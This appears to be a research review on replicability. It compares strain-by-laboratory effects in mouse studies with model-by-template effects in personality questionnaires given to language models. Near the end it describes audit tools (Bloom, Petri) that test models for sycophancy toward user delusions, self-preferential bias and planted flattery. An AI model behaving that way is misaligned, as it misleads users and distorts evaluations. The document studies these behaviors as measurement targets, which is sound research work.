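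Some of the 59 "non-replicable" findings were probably real, because three laboratories make a weak test when the interaction is large. If γ is 1, as it was for some measures of distance, and two strains truly differ by a full standard deviation, three laboratories with 10 mice per strain would confirm the difference only about one time in five. Jaljuli and colleagues also chose studies with many significant results, because only those results could change under the correction. Their 59.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often mouse studies in general go wrong.

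There is too little evidence on drugs to support a conclusion. Of the researchers' 60 comparisons involving the antidepressant fluoxetine, only 13 were replicable. The original study had detected 3 of these 13, and 1 remained after correction. In the full data from that study, the correction removed 204 of 276 significant strain differences in the drug's effect, but nobody has repeated most of those comparisons to check whether the removals were correct.

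### How well can three laboratories estimate γ?

Three laboratories and six strains give only (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10 independent pieces of information about the interaction. For the body weight example, standard methods give a 95% confidence interval for γ of about 0.33 to 1.10, so the corrected standard error could reasonably be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.3 grams. Even 0.9 grams is well above the uncorrected 0.63, so a rough correction is still better than none.

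Testing 30 strains makes the estimate of γ more precise, but the estimate will still be too small if the three laboratories are unusually alike. The two laboratories in Tel Aviv had separate buildings, staff and schedules, but they used the same food, type of cage and tracking software. Laboratories in different countries would probably have less in common.

Benjamini acknowledges that the group never had a random sample of laboratories, and still thinks it better to treat them as random than as fixed. He also describes a compromise from the statistician John Tukey:

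error variance = usual variance + c × (random-laboratory variance − usual variance)

Here c ranges from 0, where the result applies only to the laboratories in the study, to 1, where it applies to laboratories in general. For the body weight example, a c of 0.5 gives a standard error of 1.01 grams. Tukey advised researchers to learn realistic values of c from experience. Without such values, researchers have to judge how typical the laboratories are. Treating the laboratories fully as a random sample (c = 1) is safer when a result is meant to hold anywhere.

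A team that wants to use the correction also needs γ for its own measure. The Mouse Phenome Database's *Replicability analysis* tool calculates it from at least three earlier data sets, each from a different laboratory. The protocols may differ somewhat, for example in arena size. Karp noted in 2018 that no estimate was available for most traits. The inventors of a new behavioral test cannot use the correction until other laboratories have tried the test.

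Comparing γ between measures can also show researchers which measures need work. Jaljuli and colleagues found that γ was near or above 1 for distance traveled but about half as large for time in the center, which was recorded in the same sessions. Tail suspension had a small γ even though the laboratories recorded it with different equipment. Tracking noise may be one reason for the high γ for distance. Earlier work found that without proper smoothing, tracking software could record an anesthetized mouse as traveling tens of meters. In the 1999 study, the three laboratories used monitors from one manufacturer, and the interaction for distance implies a γ of about 0.33. The two studies used different strains, so equipment is not the only possible explanation, but better measurement could plausibly reduce the disagreement between laboratories, whereas the correction only accounts for it.

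### Accuracy, animals and cost

The table compares the two approaches under the random-laboratory model, using the same values as before (σ_SL = 0.5 and σ = 1) and assuming that the researchers know γ.

| Design | Typical miss | Chance of a significant result if the average difference is 0 | Chance of detecting an average difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 16 mice per strain, usual test | 0.79 | 38% | 65% |
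| One laboratory, 16 mice per strain, corrected | 0.79 | 5% | 24% |
| One laboratory, unlimited mice, corrected | 0.71 | 5% | 29% |
| Four laboratories, 4 mice per strain in each, corrected | 0.50 | 5% | 52% |

With the same 32 mice, four laboratories would detect the difference about twice as often as one laboratory that uses the correction. A single laboratory could not match that rate even with unlimited mice. In the test by Jaljuli and colleagues, the correction reduced power much less than it does here, because many of the strain differences were large. A single laboratory that applies the correction will rarely detect small effects, such as those of many knockouts.

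The two approaches also work well together, because a value of γ from earlier studies makes up for having so few laboratories. With that value, the four laboratories have a 52% chance of detecting the difference. If they had to estimate the interaction from their own two strains, the chance would fall to about 30%.

Whether a multi-laboratory study uses more animals depends on how researchers plan it. Voelkl and colleagues divided the same total number of animals among laboratories, so their design needed no extra animals as long as the study was large enough to begin with. Jaljuli and colleagues count additional animals as a drawback because they have in mind a full replication in each laboratory before anyone knows whether the finding matters. Voelkl and colleagues argue that small, uniform experiments save animals only if nobody has to repeat them, in reply to the usual ethical case for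 standardization. According to Karp, NC3Rs now defines reduction in terms of robust, reproducible experiments that add to knowledge, and not only as using the fewest animals per experiment.

The other difficulties are mostly organizational. Each laboratory needs its own permits, trained staff, equipment and time for the mice to settle in. Jaljuli and colleagues add that it is hard to recruit partners for an unpublished finding. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* describes the approach as still novel in laboratory research, although it is common in clinical trials. But it is becoming more practical. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (2026) describes a network of six laboratories that tested treatments in animals, with random assignment and blinded scoring, to show that such work is feasible.

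The correction takes a team almost no extra work, but only because other laboratories have already collected the data needed to estimate γ. It is therefore most useful for early work on well-known tests, when a team must choose which of many possible findings to pursue. Voelkl and colleagues want multi-laboratory studies to be standard in the last stage of animal research before human trials. The extra organization is easiest to justify at that stage because few candidates remain and a wrong answer has serious consequences.

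### Should heterogenization be the default?

The experts who met in Blonay in 2019 recommended in 2020 that heterogenization become the default for almost all animal experiments, including exploratory ones. A team could vary chosen conditions, such as the animals' sex, strain, age or housing, or use several batches or laboratories so that many conditions vary at once. Full standardization would remain acceptable if earlier work had found the outcome to be robust, or if the question concerned only one specific setting.

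Under the recommendations, researchers would state their inference space, meaning the animals and conditions to which they want the result to apply, and explain how their design covers it. The experts asked journals and funders to require this statement. They did not list conditions that everyone must vary, and they admitted that for most treatments nobody knew which conditions matter or how widely to vary them.

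That gap makes the general default premature as a way to get laboratories to agree. The 2018 simulation supports using several laboratories, but it cannot show that a team can reproduce the differences between laboratories by varying age or housing within one. The trials since 2020 that varied experimenters and breeding sites found no clear benefit. A balanced design with blocks does little harm, though Karp warns that many biologists lack the training to design and analyze such experiments.

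The case for stating the inference space is much stronger, because doing so requires no extra animals and does not depend on guessing the right condition to vary. If a team claims to describe the strains in general, and not only the mice in its own rooms, reviewers can ask for a second laboratory or a corrected interval.

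## How much do language model personality scores depend on the prompt template?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have given them disposition tests, which are meant to measure stable tendencies such as personality traits or values. Most of the personality tests are questionnaires written for people. Researchers usually put every item in the same prompt template, a fixed wording and layout, which is a kind of standardization. Switching to another template that means the same to a person can change many of the answers. Few studies have measured how often it also changes how models compare with one another.

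### How a model takes a questionnaire

Most of the questionnaires cover the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt contains an instruction telling the model to rate a statement about itself, the statement or "item" (for example, "Is talkative"), and the answer options, which usually run from strong agreement to strong disagreement in five steps. A program converts the reply into a score from 1 to 5. Agreement with an item such as "Tends to be quiet" counts against extraversion, so the program reverses that score. The model's extraversion score is the average over all the extraversion items. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items across the five traits, and other common questionnaires have 120 or 300.

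The researcher also has to decide whether to give each item in a separate conversation or the whole questionnaire in one, so that earlier answers stay in the prompt for later items. The researcher can then let the model write its reply or use a program to look up how probable each answer option is, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

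The table shows one item in two templates, both adapted from templates that *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) took from earlier studies by other groups.

| Part | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Here is a statement about you: "I am the life of the party." How accurate is it? | Read this description of a person and rate how much that person is like you. |
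| Options | Five, from (A) very accurate to (E) very inaccurate | Five, from 1 = very much like me to 5 = not like me at all |
| Ending | Answer: | Statement: "I am the life of the party." Response: |

Someone who loves parties would choose A in the first and 1 in the second, and probably wouldn't notice that the statement had moved from the beginning to the end.

### Why repeated runs of one template agree

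Researchers often give the same questionnaire several times to check that the scores are stable. How much the answers vary from run to run depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks from its probabilities:

chance of an option at temperature T ∝ (its probability at temperature 1)^(1/T)

At a temperature near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable option. Suppose that in template 1, "moderately accurate" has a probability of 45% and "neither" has 40%. At a temperature of 1, a hundred repeats would give a mixture of answers. At 0.01, the setting Gupta and colleagues used, the ratio of 45 to 40 is raised to the hundredth power, so the model picks the first answer about 130,000 times as often as the second. If template 2 reverses the two probabilities, the model will pick "neither" just as reliably. Each template then gives stable scores, but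 the two templates disagree, and repeating either one alone would not reveal the disagreement. Repeats at a higher temperature would show that the model was close to undecided, but only for the template in use.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reliability from psychology. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeats of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that mean the same. Lin uses moral dilemmas as an example of poor parallel-forms reliability. GPT models had seemed to have human-like ethical preferences, but Oh and Demberg reversed many of them by relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

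Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, measured both kinds of reliability in seven models. They gave each model a 120-item questionnaire three times with nothing changed, then three times with one feature varied between runs. They kept the temperature at 0 except when testing the effect of temperature. The table shows the share of items that received the same score in all three runs when each item was asked in a separate conversation.

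| What differed between the three runs | Average of seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| Temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5) | 64% | 40% | 90% |
| Wording of the items | 53% | 28% | 72% |
| Wording of the options | 45% | 12% | 69% |
| Instruction | 35% | 13% | 53% |
| Order of the options | 30% | 8% | 54% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B repeated all 120 answers when nothing changed. Across three different instructions, each model's scores agreed on only 46%, 26% and 39% of the items, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when only the order of the options changed, even though each letter kept its meaning. Its scores agreed on 8% of the items, compared with the 4% expected from picking options at random.

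This measure is strict because it counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as much as a complete reversal. Answers from two runs with different instructions differed by an average of 0.5 to 1 point on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Trait scores can also be steadier than individual answers. If a template moves answers up or down at random by about a point, the average of the 24 items for one trait will move by only about 0.2. If it moves them all in the same direction, the average will move just as much as the answers do.

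Putting the whole questionnaire in one conversation usually raised agreement. For GPT-4 Turbo, agreement across option orders rose from 45% to 91%. This is weak evidence of a stable personality, because a model can become consistent by repeating its earlier answers. When Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer with the middle option, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose the middle option for every later item. The two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 of the 120 items, up from two or three.

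### How large is the effect?

Gupta and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to the 2023 version of ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, so their experiment is now mostly of historical interest. They used three prompt templates, then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. Of 30 comparisons for each model, 29 were significant for ChatGPT and 19, 26 and 24 for the Llama models, when chance would produce one or two. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47, depending on the template.

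Some of these scores are poor measures of personality. With one template, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items and averaged between 3.9 and 4 on each of the other traits. It is more likely that the model tended to choose the same option than that it was equally neurotic, open and agreeable.

In a much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) kept the instruction and the options fixed and tested 25 open models with 250 random orders of the items and 100 rewordings of each item. Even at temperature 0 and in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single item had a standard deviation above 0.3. The researchers consider this too unstable for uses that require predictable behavior.

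That is a strong conclusion to draw from a standard deviation of 0.3, which is what one gets if a model answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. The figure may also understate how much scores depend on the template as a whole, because the study did not vary instructions or option order, the two features that mattered most in the CAPE study. The researchers did rule out that the answers varied because some items make little sense for a program. When they rewrote those items, for example turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied just as much.

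Whether a template's effect is large depends on how it compares with the differences the test is supposed to detect. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Unsampled Truth* with 13 small open models, which they told to answer as one of five invented people, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off financial tasks. They wrote or collected five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option labels (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V), which gave 625 prompts for each persona and item.

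They read the probabilities of all five options and measured how far these shifted between prompts. If all the probability moves from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is one step. On the Big Five Inventory, two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the set of labels moved the answers further than rewording the item or the persona did. For a substantial share of the items, the form of the prompt explained more of the variation than the persona did.

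That last comparison is between the combined effect of four features of the form and the effect of the persona alone. If all five had equal effects, the form would account for 80%, so a share above 50% does not mean that any single feature matters more than the persona. Schwager and colleagues also acknowledge that the personas may contain too little information about the traits. Knowing that someone likes yoga, for example, barely helps predict whether they start quarrels. More informative personas would probably have reduced the form's relative effect, but the movement of half a step to a full step would still need an explanation.

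The newest study used commercial models and changed the template much less. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, with 157 items in total. For each of two prompts, they ran each model five times in English and five times in Chinese. One prompt asked the model to "decide" how accurately an item described it, and the other asked it to "indicate" this, with a few similar changes elsewhere. The options, their order and the required reply format stayed the same.

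Even so, some scores changed between the two prompts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini's scores changed little, while other models' scores changed more, in some cases mainly in one language. Scores on the moral foundations questionnaire changed the most, and those on the scales for social dominance and sadistic impulses were comparatively stable. The researchers ran the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models may explain some of the changes.

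Chance variation also explains some of these differences. Shao and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the two prompts, and that average would be above zero even if every run used the same prompt. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference will be about 0.11 even when the prompt has no effect. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were also among the models whose repeated runs agreed best, so low noise may explain part of their apparent insensitivity to the prompt.

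The prompts also affected whether the models answered at all. With the first prompt, 13% of the items had no valid answer after five attempts, and this share ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A trait score is the average of the items the model answered, so it can change if a new prompt leads the model to skip different items, even if its answers to the items it completes under both prompts stay the same.

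Tests of values point to a similar but milder problem. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five prompts for each of several tasks and found that answers to a values questionnaire were moderately sensitive to wording, while choices in concrete scenarios hardly changed. Changing the language of the questionnaire also had little effect, and the resulting value profiles correlated at .95 or higher. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), questionnaire scores for three models varied widely when the questions were reworded, but less when only a line of framing was added to the prompt. The effect of changing a template therefore depends a good deal on which part changes.

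### Do templates change the differences between models?

A template can shift all models' scores by the same amount, like a laboratory effect in the mouse studies. This matters only when comparing the scores with human norms or with scores from a study that used another template. A model-by-template interaction, the counterpart of a strain-by-laboratory interaction, is more serious because it can change how the models compare with each other.

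Gupta and colleagues did not analyze this interaction, but they published the averages needed to do so. These are the scores for openness in their three templates. (Template 3 has no list of options and asks for a number from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree".)

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.29 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
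| Llama 2 13B | 4.00 | 2.11 | 4.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.07 |

All four models score lower with template 2 than with template 1, and most of the drop is common to all of them. With template 3, ChatGPT drops from first place to last, and Llama 2 13B moves from last to first. In an analysis of variance on the twelve averages, the template accounts for 47% of the variation, the interaction between model and template for 44%, and the model for only 9%. The models' overall averages differ no more than the interaction alone would predict, so these data give no reason to call any of the four more open than the others.

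This is a clear case of an interaction, but it involves four old models, at least one of which sometimes gave nearly the same answer to every item. Template 3 also uses the low number for agreement. A model that treated 5 as "agree" would have its score reversed, and if only some models did this, their ranking could change simply because they had reversed the scale.

The later personality studies provide less direct evidence. Sandhan, Tosato, Schwager and their colleagues measured how much each model's answers changed, not whether the models kept their order. Shao and colleagues could have checked the order, since they tested nine models with two matched prompts, but they reported only the size of each model's change and whether scores rose or fell on average. Their results imply some interaction between model and prompt, because the difference between two models changes when one model's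 scores move and the other's don't. Whether the change is large enough to reorder the models is unknown.

They also found that differences between models can persist when the text changes substantially. A classifier trained on the English questionnaires identified the model from its Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the other direction, compared with 11% by chance. But a classifier can recognize a model from a distinctive pattern of answers and unanswered items across the 157 items, even if two models have swapped places on extraversion. Training the classifier on one prompt and testing it on the other would be a useful next step, and the researchers have made the data public.

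Outside personality testing, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) explicitly estimated the interaction between model and prompt. It treated three prompt styles as a sample of those in common use and attributed little of the variation to the prompt, even counting that interaction. Large interactions are therefore not inevitable, and researchers have to measure them for each test.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

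*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) is the most direct study of model rankings and the main argument that prompt sensitivity is overstated. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, which are tests with correct answers, with 12 templates each. They scored the replies in two ways. The traditional method uses fixed rules, such as searching the reply for an answer in the expected format or comparing the probabilities of the options. In the other method, a second language model judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

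On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when answers were scored by the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so most of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring. The average correlation between templates in the rankings of four open models also rose from .30 to .92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rules already recognized equivalent answers, the correlation was .96 with either method.

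This is convincing evidence about those benchmarks. *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that a model acting as judge is itself sensitive to its prompt, and that researchers need to measure this sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had partly addressed this by trying a second judge, which gave nearly identical results, and by having people check the answers.

The finding only partly applies to questionnaires. A judge can recognize that "B", "(b)" and "moderately accurate" are the same answer, which helps if a program has been misreading replies. But if a model's answer changes from "moderately accurate" to "neither" when the template changes, a judge can't fix that, because both answers are valid and the difference between them is what is being measured.

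A model that knows the answer to a science question also has something to keep its replies the same in every template. On a questionnaire it may be nearly undecided, and then a small change in the prompt can tip the balance. The hardest benchmark in the study, a set of graduate-level science questions, fits this explanation. Even with a judge, the correlation between rankings was only .50 for the four open models. People who checked one model's answers found that 52% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates, compared with 86% for the school questions. (Models with similar accuracy also change places easily, which may explain part of the low correlation.)

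Misread replies can explain very little of the variation in the study by Tosato and colleagues. They told the models to reply with a single digit, and none of the replies were invalid in the experiments on item wording and model size. Schwager and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B and 14B put less than 2.2% of their probability on answers outside the listed options, but equivalent prompts still moved their answers by about 0.6 steps.

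Schwager and colleagues relied on the probabilities of the option labels, which earlier work had found to disagree with the answers that models write out. They leave open whether the form of the prompt would matter as much if they sampled many written replies instead.

An older study suggests that the template matters less. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and option orders. According to Sandhan and colleagues, the study found personality tests largely robust, because a model's trait profiles clustered in one region of the possible range instead of scattering across it. That is a much easier standard to meet than giving the same answer to the same item, so this result and the CAPE study can both be right. A model may come out as fairly agreeable under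 any reasonable template, while its exact score, and perhaps its place among similar models, depends on the template.

### Are newer models steadier?

Larger models often answer more consistently, but not always. Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied less in larger models, and *Humanizing LLMs* reports that the larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave more reliable scores. Part of the improvement may be superficial, because large models give more extreme answers, and an answer already at the end of the scale can move in only one direction. In the study by Schwager and colleagues, the average distance between equivalent prompts fell from 1.05 steps in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.58 in the largest, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in the Ministral 3 models and from 0.54 to 0.64 in the Gemma 4 models.

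Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made answers more variable in most of the cases that Tosato and colleagues tested. They used models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The models produced different justifications in different runs and then reached different answers.

None of these studies gave the same templates to a long series of releases from one developer. The closest comparison is in the CAPE study, where GPT-4 Turbo had higher agreement than GPT-3.5 Turbo across option wordings (69% vs. 12%), option orders (45% vs. 12%) and instructions (53% vs. 26%), but lower agreement when the items were reworded (54% vs. 72%). Both models are now old, and the newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026.

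## What can tests of language model dispositions take from the mouse studies?

A personality difference between two language models, measured with one prompt template, may hold only for that template, just as a strain difference measured in one laboratory may hold only there. The mouse studies provide a way to calculate how much this matters and some experience of which remedies work. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so the analogy still needs to be tested before it can be treated as an established method.

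Writers on AI testing have taken other lessons from animal research. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that a badly designed test can hide an ability or falsely suggest one. For example, dogs at first seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because the movable container in the test distracted them. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five principles from animal cognition research for evaluating language models.

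*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from Würbel's. Early comparative psychologists relied on anecdotes, some of which may have been flukes, so their successors insisted on reproducible conditions and on animals that every laboratory could raise in the same controlled way. The paper warns that language model researchers are repeating the early psychologists' mistakes. Controlled conditions are a good defense against anecdotes, such as a striking reply that a chatbot gave once, but not against a result that can be reproduced reliably with one template and not at all with another.

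The closest published argument comes from the psychology of language, where Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. If an experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that people type the nouns faster, testing more people makes the estimate more precise for those 40 words, but an experimenter who picked other words might find the reverse. The words have the same statistical role as laboratories in the mouse studies. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to claims about GPT-4. It adds that intuition is a poor guide to which details of a prompt matter, because a change that makes no difference to people may still affect a model.

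### From strains and laboratories to models and templates

| Mouse study | Language model test |
|---|---|
| Strain | Model |
| Individual mouse | One run of the test |
| Laboratory | Prompt template, or a research team with all its habits |
| Laboratory effect | A template shifts every model's score equally |
| Strain-by-laboratory interaction | Model-by-template interaction |
| Harmonization | All teams use the same template |
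| Heterogenization | One team gives every model several templates |

The second row is the weakest match, because two mice of one strain have lived separate lives, while two runs of a model differ only in the random draws that pick each token. Lin warns that treating a thousand replies from one model as a thousand independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. At a temperature of 0, repeated runs come close to Würbel's imaginary laboratory, where all mice of a strain behave identically.

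The counterpart of a laboratory could be a template or a research team. A template is a single condition that researchers can specify and copy. A research team is more like a real laboratory because it brings many conditions at once: the template, any standing instructions to the model, the temperature, the scoring rules and the model version available at the time. When two teams' results disagree, the template may therefore be only one of the reasons. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) warn that the field lacks clear guidelines on method, which raises doubts about whether its findings replicate and generalize.

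Results can also change over time, as when Crabbe's laboratory could no longer reproduce its own result on knockout mice and alcohol. Tests of a language model may change in the same way if a company updates the model between rounds of testing without telling anyone. Researchers can avoid this by downloading a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), but not all companies release them.

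### Why more runs do not help

Suppose researchers want to know whether model A is more extraverted than model B on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the sampling noise. Each model also has its own deviation with each template, the interaction, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance formula from the mouse studies, extended to several templates, gives

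variance of the difference = 2 × 0.3² ÷ (number of templates) + 2 × 0.5² ÷ (total runs per model)

The standard error is the square root of this variance.

| Design for each model | True standard error | Standard error from sampling noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 100 runs | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 1 template, 1,000 runs | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 10 templates, 10 runs each | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100 templates, 1 run each | 0.08 | 0.07 |

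A team that runs one template 100 times and calculates its uncertainty only from the scatter among runs would report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.14. That interval would contain the average difference over all templates only about 25% of the time. Running the template 1,000 times would hardly improve the estimate. Spreading the original 100 runs over ten templates would reduce the error by almost two thirds.

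To get a correct interval from ten templates, the team should treat each template as a block: give both models every template, subtract B's score from A's on each, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the ten differences. If a reader instead compares two papers that tested different models with different templates, the scores can't be paired, and template shifts common to all models add to the error. If such shifts also had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with one template per model would rise from 0.43 to 0.60.

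The interaction of 0.3 is a guess. The openness scores of the four older models in the previous section imply about 0.7, but some of those models may have misread the reversed scale. If the interaction were 0.1, a single template would give a standard error of only 0.16, and the usual interval would contain the true value about 62% of the time. Closely related models, like closely related strains, may also respond similarly to a template, which would make comparisons between them more reliable. The benefit of extra templates therefore depends on the size of the interaction, which hardly anyone has measured for personality tests of current models.

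### Varying the questionnaire

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt on a large scale. They gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related scales, on subjects such as aggression and creativity. Each item appeared in 1,250 prompts, one for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions, five instructions and five sets of answer options. Each model gave 523,750 answers in total.

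The researchers then asked whether the prompts that raised a trait on one questionnaire also raised it on the other. For GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, the correlation averaged .90. It was .59 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and about zero for the three Llama 2 models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Every prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched a self-description, so the 50 descriptions changed which character the model was supposed to play. A correlation of .90 shows that the model plays an assigned character consistently on two questionnaires, but not that it has a stable personality when nobody assigns it one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents the work as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots, but the validation mainly concerns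 how well models imitate people.

Both questionnaires also used the same instructions and answer options, which could by themselves raise the correlation if they pushed answers toward one end of the scale. Such a push should also make different traits correlate with each other, so the researchers partly checked for it by requiring the correlation for the same trait to exceed those between different traits by an average of at least .40. GPT-4o passed with a difference of .48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with .28, even though its questionnaires correlated at .84.

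Serapio-García and colleagues did not report how the models' rankings changed with the template, but they published their data. Every model answered the same 25 combinations of instruction and answer options. Averaging over the self-descriptions within each combination would take an afternoon and would directly estimate the model-by-template interaction for 18 models.

*The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) presents a program that gives questionnaires to several models under different personas. In a study with the University of Edinburgh, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok answered scales of left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. The six prompts ranged from simply asking for a rating to telling the model to answer as an extremely liberal or extremely conservative American. The models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism when they had no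 political persona, and unrealistically high when they answered as extreme conservatives.

Repeated runs of one prompt often varied by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, and Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos rightly conclude that researchers need few repeats. But the low noise also makes a single template more misleading. If the sampling noise in the example above were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the interval from 100 runs on one template would contain the average difference only about 5% of the time. Researchers should use the runs they save to test other templates.

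Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos treat variation between personas as a result rather than as error. This makes sense because a persona changes the model's task, whereas replacing the letters A to E with numbers does not. The scores under the six prompts form something like a reaction norm, and two models with the same neutral score may respond to the personas very differently. But each persona had only one wording, so the study could not separate the persona's effect from that of its wording. A model's score as an "extremely liberal person in the US", for example, may depend partly on that phrase.

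### Varying the situation

Automated audits observe how a model behaves in many invented situations instead of giving it a questionnaire. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that uses language models for the whole process. The researcher describes a behavior, and an evaluator model invents scenarios that might bring it out. The evaluator then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

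The team tested 16 models for four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions) and self-preferential bias (favoring an option because it is the model's own). For each model and behavior, Bloom produced three sets of 100 conversations. The share of conversations that scored 7 or more generally varied little between the three sets.

The researchers tested whether Bloom could detect a tendency that was really there by secretly instructing models to act out ten unusual behaviors, such as flattery or growing more and more cheerful. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed as often. This is better evidence of validity than agreement between prompts, because the researchers knew what the tool should find. Natural tendencies may be subtler than instructed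 ones, though.

The three sets of conversations came from the same settings, so their agreement is like the agreement between repeated experiments in one laboratory. The researchers also changed the settings while testing four Claude models for self-preferential bias. They reported the rankings' agreement as Kendall's W, which can be converted to the average correlation between rankings from each pair of settings.

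| Setting that changed | Kendall's W | Average correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | .66 | about .6 |
| Maximum length of the conversation | .63 | about .5 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | .38 | about .2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under almost every setting, while the order of the other three changed considerably. With only four models, the correlations are rough, and the last is not significantly different from zero. But they illustrate a general problem with multi-scenario designs. Even if Bloom generates a hundred different scenarios, they all share one evaluator with one level of reasoning effort, and averaging over scenarios does not reduce the effect of a condition they share.

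The results also depended on which model was the evaluator. For some of the planted behaviors, four models each ran the same scenarios. With GPT-5 as the evaluator, the model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points with the other evaluators. A team that used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

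Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a related tool that deals with part of this problem. Every tested model faced the same 181 starting instructions, once with each of two models running the conversation. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. The starting instructions work as blocks, and averaging across evaluators and judges makes the result depend less on any one of them. Bloom generated separate scenarios for each model, so a model could by chance get more provocative ones. Bloom can also use identical prompts, but only for single question-and-answer exchanges.

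### Does a stable score measure the trait?

Another approach is to look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. The method in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To measure extraversion, the researchers prompt the model to behave in an outgoing way, in a reserved way and neutrally, and average its activations in each case. They draw a line from the reserved average to the outgoing one and find how far along it the neutral average lies, from 0 at the reserved end to 1 at the outgoing end. A judge model also scores the reserved and outgoing replies from 0 to 100. Then

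trait score = reserved score + position × (outgoing score − reserved score)

If the reserved replies score 10, the outgoing ones score 90 and the neutral position is 0.4, the model's extraversion score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

The researchers tried ten sets of prompts on three small open models. For every trait, the activation scores varied less between prompt sets than scores from two questionnaires or from judged answers to open-ended questions. These are the openness scores of two of the models, with the standard deviation over reworded or replaced questions:

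| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 86.0 ± 3.4 |
| Open-ended questions, judged | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 1.9 |
| Activations | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |

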